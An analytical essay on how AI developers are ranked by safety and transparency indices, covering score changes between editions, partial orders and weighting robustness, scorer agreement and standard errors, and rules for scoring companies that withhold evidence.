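The one-point difference in SaferAI's study is a poor reason to choose Meta over Google DeepMind. There is much stronger evidence that Google DeepMind does more testing and research, though the study gives good reason to doubt that the company has promised to keep doing it.

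### Movement between editions

The AI Safety Index's ranking also changes from one edition to the next. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The table shows the scores of the eight companies that appear in both editions, along with their July 2025 scores where they exist.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
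|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The top three have kept the same order throughout. In December, only 0.19 points separated the other five, from xAI in fourth place to Alibaba Cloud in eighth. By July 2026, half of the ten pairs among those five had switched order. This gives a tau of 0, so the December order of those five did not predict their July order.

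Meta would have risen to fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10 instead of going up by 0.22, because the scores of xAI and Z.ai fell below 1.10. xAI's drop in the ranking depended more on its own score. If that had stayed at 1.17, xAI would have come fifth.

There is some evidence that both companies changed their conduct. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta ran more internal and external tests and published a more detailed framework. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Meta ignored the institute's survey in December but answered it the following summer, when xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing, where xAI's grade fell from a C to a D. That drop accounts for roughly a third of xAI's overall loss. A company can therefore improve its score by filling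 in a form, although the public also learns something about a company when it stops answering questions about safety.

The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, can't explain much of xAI's fall. Both belong to the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F in December. An F covers any average below 0.7, and the domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a worse result there could have lowered xAI's total by at most about 0.12 points, out of a fall of 0.52. Meta's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D-, but improvements in other domains more than made up for it.

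Incidents had affected grades even before there was an indicator for them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the December edition, attributed much of a general drop in current harms scores to incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain had fallen from a B to a C- since July. But the institute had also replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with different benchmarks, so some of the drop may reflect the new tests.

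The panel also changed, as two of the eight December reviewers had left by the following summer and one new reviewer had joined. If all eight had graded every domain, and the two who left had given some company one grade point more than the other six did, their departure alone would have lowered that company's score by 0.25. That is more than the December gap between fourth and eighth place. Nobody outside the institute knows whether anything like this happened.

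DeepSeek's scores are a reason to be cautious about all these changes. The company gained 0.65 points between July and December 2025, then lost 0.55 by July 2026, and it had no published safety framework on either of the last two dates. The December edition added a guide to Chinese regulation for reviewers, which may explain some of the gain, but the institute kept the guide in the July 2026 edition, when the score fell. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek became much safer and then much less safe within a year. If its score can change that much for other reasons, xAI's loss of 0.52 is weaker evidence of worsening conduct than it first appears.

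The order changed more in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues give scores from 2023, 2024 and 2025 for six companies: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among these, Meta ranked first in 2023 and OpenAI second. By 2025, Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. The tau between the 2023 and 2025 orders is −0.6, so the ranking nearly reversed.

AI21 Labs almost certainly disclosed more, because its score rose from 25 points to 66 even though the test had become stricter. The falls are harder to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. All of them faced the same new test, so its difficulty alone can't explain why Meta lost so much more than Google. But the new indicators may have moved the test towards subjects on which Meta happened to be secretive.

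The questions about basic facts, such as a model's size and design, show how a new test can lower a score. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), OpenAI earned half the available points for these facts and Google earned two thirds. The 2025 test combines most of these facts into one indicator, and a company earns the point only if it discloses every fact in that indicator. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that both companies scored zero for model information that year. A company could have lost those points without withdrawing any information. But Google lost them too, so this change does not explain how OpenAI fell behind Google.

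Disagreement between scorers is too small to explain the largest falls in companies' scores. The two people who scored each item agreed 85.3% of the time in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and 89.4% in 2025. If they had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, that would have shifted a typical company's score by about 2.5 points between the two editions. This could account for Amazon's loss of 2 points, but not for OpenAI's loss of 14 or Meta's loss of 29.

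## How much of the order survives if the categories are not added up?

An overall score lets a company offset a bad grade in one domain with a good grade in another. Carlsen and Brüggemann call this compensation in *An Analysis of the 'Failed States Index' by Partial Order Methodology*. They studied an index that ranks 177 countries by adding up twelve measures of instability, which they liken to adding apples and oranges. They propose ranking by dominance instead, which places one country above another only if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Applying the same test to the six domain grades in the AI Safety Index preserves most of the published order.

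### The order on letter grades

The nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition form 36 pairs. If we assume for now that their letter grades contain no error, one company dominates the other in 31 of those pairs. In the diagram below, a company dominates every company you can reach from it by following the lines downwards.

```
               Anthropic
                   |
                OpenAI
                   |
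            Google DeepMind
              /          \
          Meta        Alibaba Cloud
          /  \             |
         /    \          Z.ai
        /      \         /
      xAI       DeepSeek
         \       /
          Mistral
```

The top three form a simple sequence. OpenAI matches or trails Anthropic in every domain, and Google DeepMind matches or trails OpenAI. The other six companies have lower grades than Google DeepMind in all six domains.

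Below that, the order branches. Five pairs are incomparable, because each company has the better letter somewhere.

| Pair | Where the first company leads | Where the second company leads |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Z.ai | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing | Current harms |
| Meta and Alibaba Cloud | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing | Current harms |
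| Z.ai and xAI | Current harms | Risk assessment, safety frameworks |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | Current harms, governance | Risk assessment, safety frameworks |
| xAI and DeepSeek | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, information sharing | Current harms |

### What rounding hides

Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai on letter grades because it has a better grade in governance. But Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher, so it must score higher in a domain where their letters match. The two companies are therefore incomparable on the underlying domain scores.

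The same thing happens at the top. Anthropic dominates OpenAI on letter grades, and both have a C+ in risk assessment. But the Future of Life Institute writes that OpenAI leads in that domain and Anthropic leads in the other five, so OpenAI presumably has the higher average in risk assessment. Two reviewers singled out the breadth of OpenAI's testing, although another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and autonomous AI research.

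At least seven pairs are therefore incomparable on the unrounded scores. The five in the table remain so, because when two letters differ, the company with the better letter always has the higher average. The 18 comparisons between the top three companies and the other six are also certain, because their letters differ in every domain. In each of the remaining 11 pairs, the companies have the same letter in at least one domain, so nobody outside the institute can tell which is ahead there.

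Most of these doubtful cases involve existential safety, where all six lower companies have an F. Reviewers welcomed Meta's first steps on extreme risks and found little sign of engagement at the other five. If the institute rounds domain averages down, as it appears to do with overall scores, Meta's average is therefore probably not far below the 0.7 needed for a D-. The institute could settle all 11 cases by publishing the domain averages.

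### Weights that reverse an order

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that company A's composite score is at least as high as company B's under every set of non-negative weights exactly when A dominates B, meaning that A is at least as good as B on every criterion.

To prove this, let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be company A's and company B's scores on criterion *i*, and let *w*ᵢ be its weight. A's overall lead is the sum of *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over all the criteria. If A is at least as good on every criterion, no term is negative, so the lead is not negative either. If A is worse on even one criterion, putting all the weight on that criterion puts B ahead.

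If A and B tie on one criterion and A leads on all the others, A's composite is never lower than B's. The composites are equal when all the weight is on the tied criterion, and A's is higher whenever every criterion has some weight. A leads under every set of non-negative weights only if it is strictly better on every criterion.

For any incomparable pair, some choice of weights will therefore reverse the order. One way is to raise the weight on the criterion where the lower-ranked company has its biggest advantage until that company leads overall.

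Meta's overall score is 1.32 and Alibaba Cloud's is 0.87, a lead of 0.45. Since this is an average over six domains, Meta's leads must add up to 2.70. In current harms, Meta has a D- (0.7) and Alibaba Cloud has a C- (1.7), so Meta trails there by about 1.0. Its leads in the other five domains must then add up to 3.70, an average of 0.74. If current harms has weight *h* and the other domains share the rest equally, Meta's overall lead is

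0.74(1 − *h*) − 1.0*h* = 0.74 − 1.74*h*.

This reaches zero when *h* is about 43%, compared with 17% under equal weights. Each letter grade covers a range, so Alibaba Cloud's true advantage in current harms could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, which puts that value of *h* between about 38% and 50%.

Current harms is the only domain that mainly covers outcomes, so giving it a weight of 50% means weighting outcomes and companies' practices equally. Someone who did this would rank both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai above Meta. That weighting seems reasonable for a person who distrusts written policies, although the institute warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate real harm.

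Among the other incomparable pairs in the table, Z.ai would pass Meta only if current harms had a weight of at least 38%. xAI would pass Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud only if risk assessment had a weight of at least 32%, and DeepSeek would pass xAI only if current harms had a weight of at least 29%.

The two pairs that rounding had concealed differ greatly in how much the weights must change to reverse their order. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in risk assessment is less than 0.4, because both companies have a C+. Risk assessment would therefore need more than about 57% of the weight for OpenAI to come first, if the other domains shared the rest equally. If Alibaba Cloud leads Z.ai by 0.7 in governance, as the letter values suggest, raising that domain's weight from 17% to 18% would be enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

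Foster and colleagues turn this idea into a measure from 0 to 1. They divide the leader's overall lead by the sum of that lead and the other company's largest advantage on any one criterion. For Meta and Alibaba Cloud this gives 0.45/(0.45 + 1.0), or about 0.31. The weights could therefore move 31% of the way from equal weighting towards any single domain before Alibaba Cloud caught up with Meta. A company that dominates another scores 1.

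Their example comes from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averaged scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia's lead has a robustness of 1 because Australia was ahead on all three measures. Ireland's has a robustness of only 0.14 because Canada was well ahead on health.

### Why so few AI developers are incomparable

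If the six domains were unrelated, almost every pair of companies would be incomparable. If each company in a pair were equally likely to lead in any domain, the chance of a particular one leading in all six would be 1 in 64. Either could do so, so only one pair in 32 would be ordered, or about one pair in the whole index. The letter grades order 31 pairs, and 18 of those are certain even without rounding.

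The share of ordered pairs varies widely in other indices. Foster and colleagues found that one country dominated the other in 69.8% of pairs in the Human Development Index, but in only 6.5% of pairs in an index of economic freedom with ten dimensions. They attribute such differences to how strongly the criteria agree with each other. More pairs also tend to be ordered when the members' scores are further apart. Among the ten countries with the highest human development, whose scores were close together, only 4 of 45 pairs were ordered. In the AI Safety Index, 18 of the 31 ordered pairs span the wide gap below Google DeepMind.

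The domains may agree because good practices tend to occur together. A company that has money, specialist staff and leaders who care about safety is likely to test its models, write policies and support outside research. The domains may also agree because the same evidence and the same people affect several grades. If a company publishes little, reviewers have little to credit in any domain. For example, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on governance for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

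Removing each domain in turn shows how much the partial order depends on it, a kind of sensitivity test that Carlsen and Brüggemann describe. On letter grades, removing risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety or information sharing leaves the relation between every pair unchanged. Removing governance only makes Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai tie. But removing current harms orders four of the five incomparable pairs, all except xAI and Alibaba Cloud. xAI would then dominate Z.ai, which now ranks two places above it.

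The current harms category also depends less on what companies choose to disclose, because outsiders run the benchmarks and journalists and courts bring incidents to light. If the other five categories agree with one another because they rely on the same disclosures, that could explain why current harms agrees with them least. But disclosure cannot be the whole explanation, because the same three companies also have the best grades in current harms.

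The reviewers also look beyond written policies. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. They gave Alibaba Cloud credit for its benchmark results although it has no published safety framework. Still, a reviewer's general opinion of a company could influence several of its grades, like the "rater effect" that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found among ESG agencies.

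Scores based on the same evidence do not always agree. SaferAI's 2025 study used only the companies' safety frameworks, yet its four dimensions order just 33 of its 66 pairs of companies. For the five companies that both ratings cover, the AI Safety Index's letter grades order all ten pairs, while SaferAI's percentages order five.

Part of the difference comes from the finer scale. In SaferAI's study, Meta and Google DeepMind fail to dominate xAI only because they trail it on governance, by one and four percentage points respectively. If gaps of less than five points counted as ties, both would dominate xAI. The other three incomparable pairs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would remain incomparable. Letter grades can therefore make an order look more complete than the underlying scores would.

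### What happens with more criteria

Adding a criterion can never make an incomparable pair comparable. If Meta leads Alibaba Cloud in one domain and trails in another, that stays true however many domains the institute adds. But a new criterion can break a dominance relation if the dominated company does better on it. It can also separate two companies that were tied on every other criterion.

Foster and colleagues show how strong the effect can be using three versions of an environmental index, which combine the same data to different degrees. With two broad variables, 47.4% of country pairs were ordered. The share fell to 4.2% with six variables and 1.5% with ten.

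They also show that adding criteria doesn't by itself break the order. If someone copied the education score in the Human Development Index and split its weight between the two copies, every comparison would stay the same. Additional criteria break the order only when their rankings differ from those of the existing criteria. In practice they usually do differ, because people split a broad category to reveal differences inside it.

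Dominance is much harder in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures are highly correlated, yet two indicators keep Anthropic from dominating OpenAI. No company dominates IBM either, because IBM satisfies six indicators that no other company does.

The AI Safety Index would probably have far more incomparable pairs if its reviewers graded each of the 37 indicators separately. Each domain grade is already a composite. For example, Anthropic's B- in current harms combines good benchmark results with criticism of its military work. Another panel with the same facts could give military work enough weight to put Anthropic below OpenAI in that domain. Comparing companies domain by domain therefore still depends on how the reviewers combined the evidence within each domain.

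### Partial orders or explicit weights?

The economist Amartya Sen defended incomplete rankings with what he called the intersection approach. It starts with all the rankings that reasonable people might hold and keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. If every set of non-negative weights counts as reasonable, the theorem above shows that the remaining comparisons are those in which one company is at least as good as the other on every criterion. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) build on Sen's argument and propose that partial orders can help with practical problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters but may still agree on some comparisons.

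In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen discusses settling for a maximal option instead of an optimal one. An optimal company would be at least as good as every rival in every domain, whereas a maximal company is one that no rival dominates. Anthropic is optimal on letter grades, but no company is optimal on the unrounded scores. On those scores, Anthropic and OpenAI are maximal, Google DeepMind may be, and the other six cannot be. A buyer who accepts the index's grades can therefore narrow nine suppliers to three without choosing any weights.

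Grades can also be compared with a benchmark instead of being added up. *From Composite Indicators to Partial Orders* develops tools for comparing full sets of grades with chosen reference sets. A regulator could require at least a D in every domain, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would meet. Meta would fail because of its F in existential safety, however transparent it was.

In *Ranking and Prioritization for Multi-indicator Systems*, Brüggemann and Patil present partial orders as a way to set priorities. They also ask whether a criterion that does little to separate the items being ranked could be dropped to save time and money. Existential safety separates no pair of AI developers that the other domains don't already separate. But dropping it would be a mistake, because none of its grades is above a D+, and the order alone would not show that even the leaders are badly prepared.

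One argument for explicit weights is that dominance ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If Alibaba Cloud were far behind Meta in five domains and barely ahead in the sixth, the two would still be incomparable, as they are now. A company could therefore avoid ranking below any rival by scoring highest in one minor domain.

Carlsen and Brüggemann describe one way to produce a full ranking from a partial order without choosing weights. Their method lists every total order consistent with the partial order and averages each member's position. The index's letter grades allow nine such orders. The published ranking isn't one of them, because it places Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud. Across the nine, Alibaba Cloud's average position is about 4.6 and Meta's is 4.8, so Alibaba Cloud would take fourth place.

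That is hard to defend as a comparison of the two companies, since Meta has the better grade in four domains and is 0.45 points ahead overall. The method gives Alibaba Cloud as much credit for beating Z.ai by a single grade in one domain as it gives Meta for beating xAI in five. It also treats all nine orders as equally plausible. A composite score at least reflects the size of the differences, and its weights are visible, so readers can object to them.

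Saisana and Tarantola (2002) define composite indicators as having parts with no common unit and no obvious weights. Sensible weights are still possible, but someone has to justify them. The OECD handbook says that building a composite owes more to craftsmanship than to accepted scientific rules, and that a composite is justified by its fitness for a purpose and its acceptance by peers. It advises builders to test whether the results change when they alter the weights or drop an indicator. They should also check for correlation between indicators, and either correct for it or treat it as a real feature of the subject. When ranking AI developers, the choice depends on whether the domains agree because of the companies' conduct or because of how raters gather evidence.

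Foster and colleagues do not want to abolish composites. As a compromise, their method lets a rater state a range of reasonable weights and keep every comparison that holds across that range. In the Human Development Index, requiring each of the three dimensions to carry at least a quarter of the weight raises the share of country pairs that can be ordered from 69.8% to 91.8%.

If each domain in the AI Safety Index must carry at least 15% of the weight, none can carry more than 25%, so the weights can move at most a tenth of the way from equality towards any single domain. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart, would remain in doubt. The next most fragile lead, xAI's over DeepSeek, would survive a move of about 15% of the way, even on the least favourable scores that the letter grades allow. The other 35 of the 36 published comparisons therefore hold throughout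 this range, if the grades themselves are accurate.

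## How precise are the scores, and what does missing evidence do to them?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports scores to two decimal places, but they contain several kinds of error. Reviewers may read the same evidence differently, and a domain average may depend on only a few opinions. Some of the evidence may be false, since the institute cannot check what companies report about themselves. Other evidence is missing because companies keep their practices private. For example, they rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, so the institute does not assess it.

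A bigger panel would average out some differences of opinion, but it would not correct errors or gaps in the evidence. All seven reviewers receive the same grading sheets, so a false claim or a missing fact can push all their grades in the same direction. Promises are particularly hard to check. xAI's safety framework committed the company to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report such results.

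### How often do scorers agree?

Of the four company ratings, only the Foundation Model Transparency Index reports how often its scorers disagreed. They disagreed on whether to award a point in 148 of 1,000 decisions for the 2023 edition and 206 of 1,400 for the 2024 edition (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*), and in 138 of 1,300 for 2025 (Wan and colleagues).

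Other projects have published similar figures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and attributed disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports on how AI models affect society. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls and disagreed mainly about safeguards that developers had described in writing without providing anything to inspect. AI safety ratings rely heavily on such descriptions.

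| What the scorers rated | Items scored twice | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of 10 developers, 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% |
| Transparency of 14 developers, 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% |
| Transparency of 13 developers, 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% |
| White House commitments of 16 companies | 480 | 75.6% |
| Reports on AI's social impacts | 390 | 85.4% |
| AI security controls | 30 | 60.0% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because scorers agree by chance more often when they have fewer marks to choose from. The transparency index has two marks, while the security assessors had four. All but one of the security assessors' 30 pairs of scores differed by at most one level. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the security controls, it was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily large disagreements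 were penalised. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.75 for social-impact reports released with a model and 0.83 for those released later.

After a rough correction for chance agreement, the two scorers' kappa on the transparency index was about 0.68 in 2023, 0.70 in 2024 and 0.78 in 2025. The correction assumes that both scorers awarded points at the rate of that year's final average score. Bommasani and colleagues had expected scoring to become less subjective in 2024, when companies began to write their own reports, because a direct answer is easier to judge than scattered documents, but agreement hardly changed that year. It rose in 2025, when fewer companies wrote reports but the team had made many of its questions more specific. The more specific questions therefore seem to have improved agreement more than the company reports did, though the list of companies had also changed.

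In 2025 the two scorers disagreed on an average of 10.6 indicators per company. If a coin toss had settled each disagreement, a company's score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two companies' scores would then have to differ by about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so the gap between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 would not be. The team discussed every disagreement, so the actual error is probably smaller. But the calculation doesn't account for cases in which both scorers made the same mistake.

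Expert panels answer broader questions, such as how good a company's governance is, and they may agree much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers on mental health. Only about 27% of the variance in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the answers. They agreed least about boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Their disagreement was systematic because they held different views of what an AI system should do for a person in distress.

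Averaging several experts' scores is more reliable than using one expert's, and by the standard formula, averaging seven such experts would raise the 27% to about 72%. The AI Safety Index probably does better, because the difference between Anthropic and Mistral is presumably larger than the difference between two chatbot answers. But outsiders cannot check this because the individual grades are confidential. Anthropic's C+ in risk assessment could come from reviewers who all gave it a C+ or from a panel split between Bs and Ds. Readers also cannot tell whether one reviewer consistently favours a company.

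*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel whose organisers also could not calculate agreement between raters, because they had not kept each rater's scores. They call fixing this "a required improvement". The Future of Life Institute presumably still has its individual grades. It could publish them without names or, if readers might guess who gave which grade, publish only how widely the grades varied in each domain.

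SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, and their account of the method gives no agreement rate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends calculating agreement before scorers discuss their differences, and keeping the original scores. Once scorers have agreed through discussion, their final scores no longer show how much room the evidence left for judgement.

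### The standard error of a panel's score

Suppose that *k* reviewers grade a company in each of the six domains, and that their grades differ from its latent merit by independent errors with a standard deviation of *s*. The average for one domain then has a standard error of *s*/√*k*. The overall score averages six of these, so its standard error is

*s*/√(6*k*).

If *s* is 0.7 (the difference between a C and a B-) and four reviewers grade each domain, the standard error is 0.7/√24, or about 0.14. Doubling the number of reviewers would reduce it to 0.10.

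Even 0.14 is large compared with some of the published gaps. With four reviewers per domain, raising a single grade from a C- to a C adds 0.3/24, or 0.0125, to a company's overall score. That is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A step at the bottom of the scale has a larger effect. An F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7, so one reviewer's choice between them can change the overall score by about 0.03.

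A reviewer who is harsh on everyone does little harm to a ranking. If one of four reviewers in a domain gives every company half a point less than it deserves, each company's average falls by 0.125 and the gaps between companies stay the same. The gap between two companies is unaffected only if she grades both and neither is close to the bottom of the scale. She cannot give Mistral less than an F, so her harshness narrows Anthropic's lead over it. If she leaves the panel, her past harshness also distorts comparisons between a company's new score and its old one.

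Favouring a single company does affect the ranking. If the same reviewer gives only Anthropic half a point too much, Anthropic's lead over every rival in that domain grows by 0.125. If she does this in all six domains, its overall lead also grows by 0.125, because averaging over the domains does not reduce an error that is the same in each.

The formula therefore gives too small a standard error if reviewers have a general opinion of each company. Suppose that the same four people grade every domain, and that half the variance in their errors comes from such opinions. The part due to opinions shrinks only with the number of reviewers, while the rest also shrinks with the number of domains. The standard error becomes

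√[(*s*²/*k*)(1/2 + 1/12)],

which is about 0.27 when *s* is 0.7. That is nearly twice the earlier figure, although the individual grades are no less accurate. Errors in the evidence come on top of this.

### Which gaps exceed the error?

Nobody outside the institute knows the real standard error, so the figures in the next table are assumptions. Each figure is applied to all nine companies, although scores based on less evidence are probably less precise. If each score has a standard error of 0.15, the gap between two scores has a standard error of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21. For two scores to differ significantly at the 95% level, the gap must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 0.42.

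| Assumed standard error of each score | Gap needed | Neighbouring gaps that pass, out of 8 | Pairs that pass, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.42 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0 | 19 |

With a standard error of 0.15, the only gaps between neighbouring developers that pass are Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta and Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI falls short, as does Z.ai's lead of 0.41 over DeepSeek, which ranks three places lower.

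With a standard error of 0.30, no company is clearly ahead of the one directly below it. Anthropic and OpenAI would still be clearly above the bottom six companies, Google DeepMind above the bottom five, and Meta above DeepSeek and Mistral. The order within the top three and within the bottom five would be unclear.

These tests are not corrected for multiple comparisons. If all nine companies were equally good, 36 tests with a 5% error rate would produce about 1.8 false differences on average. A correction would require larger gaps, so fewer pairs would pass. A gap that fails the test is only weak evidence that two companies are equally good, so declaring a tie requires a further rule.

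Changes between editions give a rough idea of which assumption is realistic. Eight companies appear in both the summer edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Their scores fell by 0.16 on average, which could mean that the panel became stricter. If no company had changed its conduct, the variation around that average would imply a standard error of about 0.19.

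This estimate may be too high, because some companies did change between editions. It may also be too low, because it misses any error present in both editions, such as a reviewer's lasting preference for one company. A standard error near 0.2 is plausible, but eight companies are too few to rule out 0.15 or 0.30.

The scores of the top three moved by no more than 0.07 between these editions, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Perhaps the leaders' scores are more precise because those companies publish more. But Google DeepMind had gained 0.32 in the previous edition, so its score is not always this steady. Better estimates of each company's standard error would matter for statistical methods that shrink noisy scores towards the average, because the amount of shrinkage depends on them.

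### The companies that did not answer

Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the institute's survey for the summer edition. The response rate had been slightly higher in December, when five of eight companies took part, according to Cumming.

Sixteen of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing, on which there is little public evidence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind either described their policies in the survey or had published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a company that ignores the survey may leave reviewers very little to grade in the governance domain.

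The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute comments that the absence of such reports does not demonstrate good accountability, but it does not tell reviewers how to grade missing evidence. Part of their disagreement may therefore come from using different grading rules.

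The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places, with an average score of 1.83. The four that did not answer hold the bottom four, with an average of 0.58. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Weaker companies may avoid awkward questions, but companies may also score badly because they did not answer.

### Three rules for missing evidence

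The simplest rule is to score missing evidence as zero. Stelling and colleagues do this when a safety framework never mentions a criterion. They argue that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. The rule also gives companies a reason to publish, and it suits the transparency index, which is meant to measure failure to disclose.

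Scoring a company zero for safety measures it hasn't disclosed often underrates its safety. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to the index, which led some companies to publish new information. Some of the measures may have been new, but probably not all of them were. A rater who had given zero to every company that had published nothing would probably have underrated several.

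A rater can instead impute a missing score, estimating it from the company's average on other criteria, its rivals' average, or what local law requires. The institute's reviewers seem to have done something like this for Chinese developers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and the institute writes that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Imputation can be more accurate than a score of zero, but only if the undisclosed practices resemble those used for the estimate. Companies decide what to publish, so their undisclosed practices may well be worse.

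The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which is to report the lowest and highest scores the missing evidence allows. In another example, Alder, Birch and Cedar are rated on ten equally weighted practices, each scored from 0 to 100. The rater has evidence on all ten practices for Alder, eight for Birch and five for Cedar.

| Company | Practices with evidence | Average on those | Silence scored as zero | Gaps filled with the company's own average | Lowest and highest possible score |
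|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Birch | 8 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 to 60 |
| Cedar | 5 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 to 80 |

Birch's known practices contribute 8 × 50, or 400 points. If its two hidden practices score 0, its average over all ten is 40. If both score 100, the total is 600 and the average is 60. The same calculation gives Cedar a range of 30 to 80.

Birch ranks above Cedar if missing evidence is scored as zero, but the order reverses if the gaps are filled in. The published ranking would depend on a rule that readers might never notice. The ranges of possible scores give only a partial order. Alder ranks above Birch because even Birch's highest possible score is lower than Alder's score. Cedar can't be ranked against either because its range includes Alder's score and all of Birch's range.

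A rater can narrow the ranges by adding an assumption that readers are willing to accept. Suppose that a company's hidden practices are, on average, no better than the ones it shows. Cedar's highest possible score then falls from 80 to 60, and Birch's falls from 60 to 50. Alder now ranks above both rivals, which settles one more pair than before, while Birch and Cedar remain unranked against each other. This assumption is weaker than scoring missing evidence as zero.

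A similar calculation is possible for the AI Safety Index. If reviewers knew nothing about governance at the four companies that did not answer the survey, their governance grades could each be anything from an F to an A+. Since governance is one of six domains, an A+ would raise a company's overall score by at most 4.3/6, or 0.72.

Even then, none of the four could reach Google DeepMind's 2.01, and DeepSeek and Mistral could not reach Meta's 1.32. Alibaba Cloud could pass Meta, and xAI might narrowly pass it too. The four would be unranked against each other, and Z.ai's 0.88 would fall inside all four ranges. These ranges exclude reviewers' errors, so they understate the total uncertainty. However, a company with A+ governance would be very unlikely to keep it secret.

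Bounds quickly become too wide to be useful. If existential safety were unknown as well, Alibaba Cloud's highest possible score would exceed Google DeepMind's. Secretive companies might also prefer bounds to a low grade, because an unranked company avoids last place. A rater who uses bounds could discourage secrecy by printing the lowest possible score prominently and listing the questions the company did not answer.

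### Is silence bad news?

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed an economic argument for treating silence harshly. Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each company knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and that readers know all this. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume an average quality of 50. Any company above 50 would then gain by publishing its evidence.

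Once those companies have published, the silent ones have an average quality of 25. Companies above 25 now gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on. In the end only the worst companies have nothing to gain, so under these conditions readers can safely assume the worst about any company that stays silent and score it zero.

The argument fails if some companies have no evidence to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies with bad results can then hide among them. Suppose that a quarter of companies, with an average quality of 50, have no test results and cannot prove it. The rest have results and publish them only if they are above 33. Half of all companies then stay silent. Half of those have no results, and the other half are hiding results that average about 17. The silent companies therefore average about 33, and readers should assume that score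 for any company that stays silent. Silence still counts against a company, but much less than it would if every company had results to publish.

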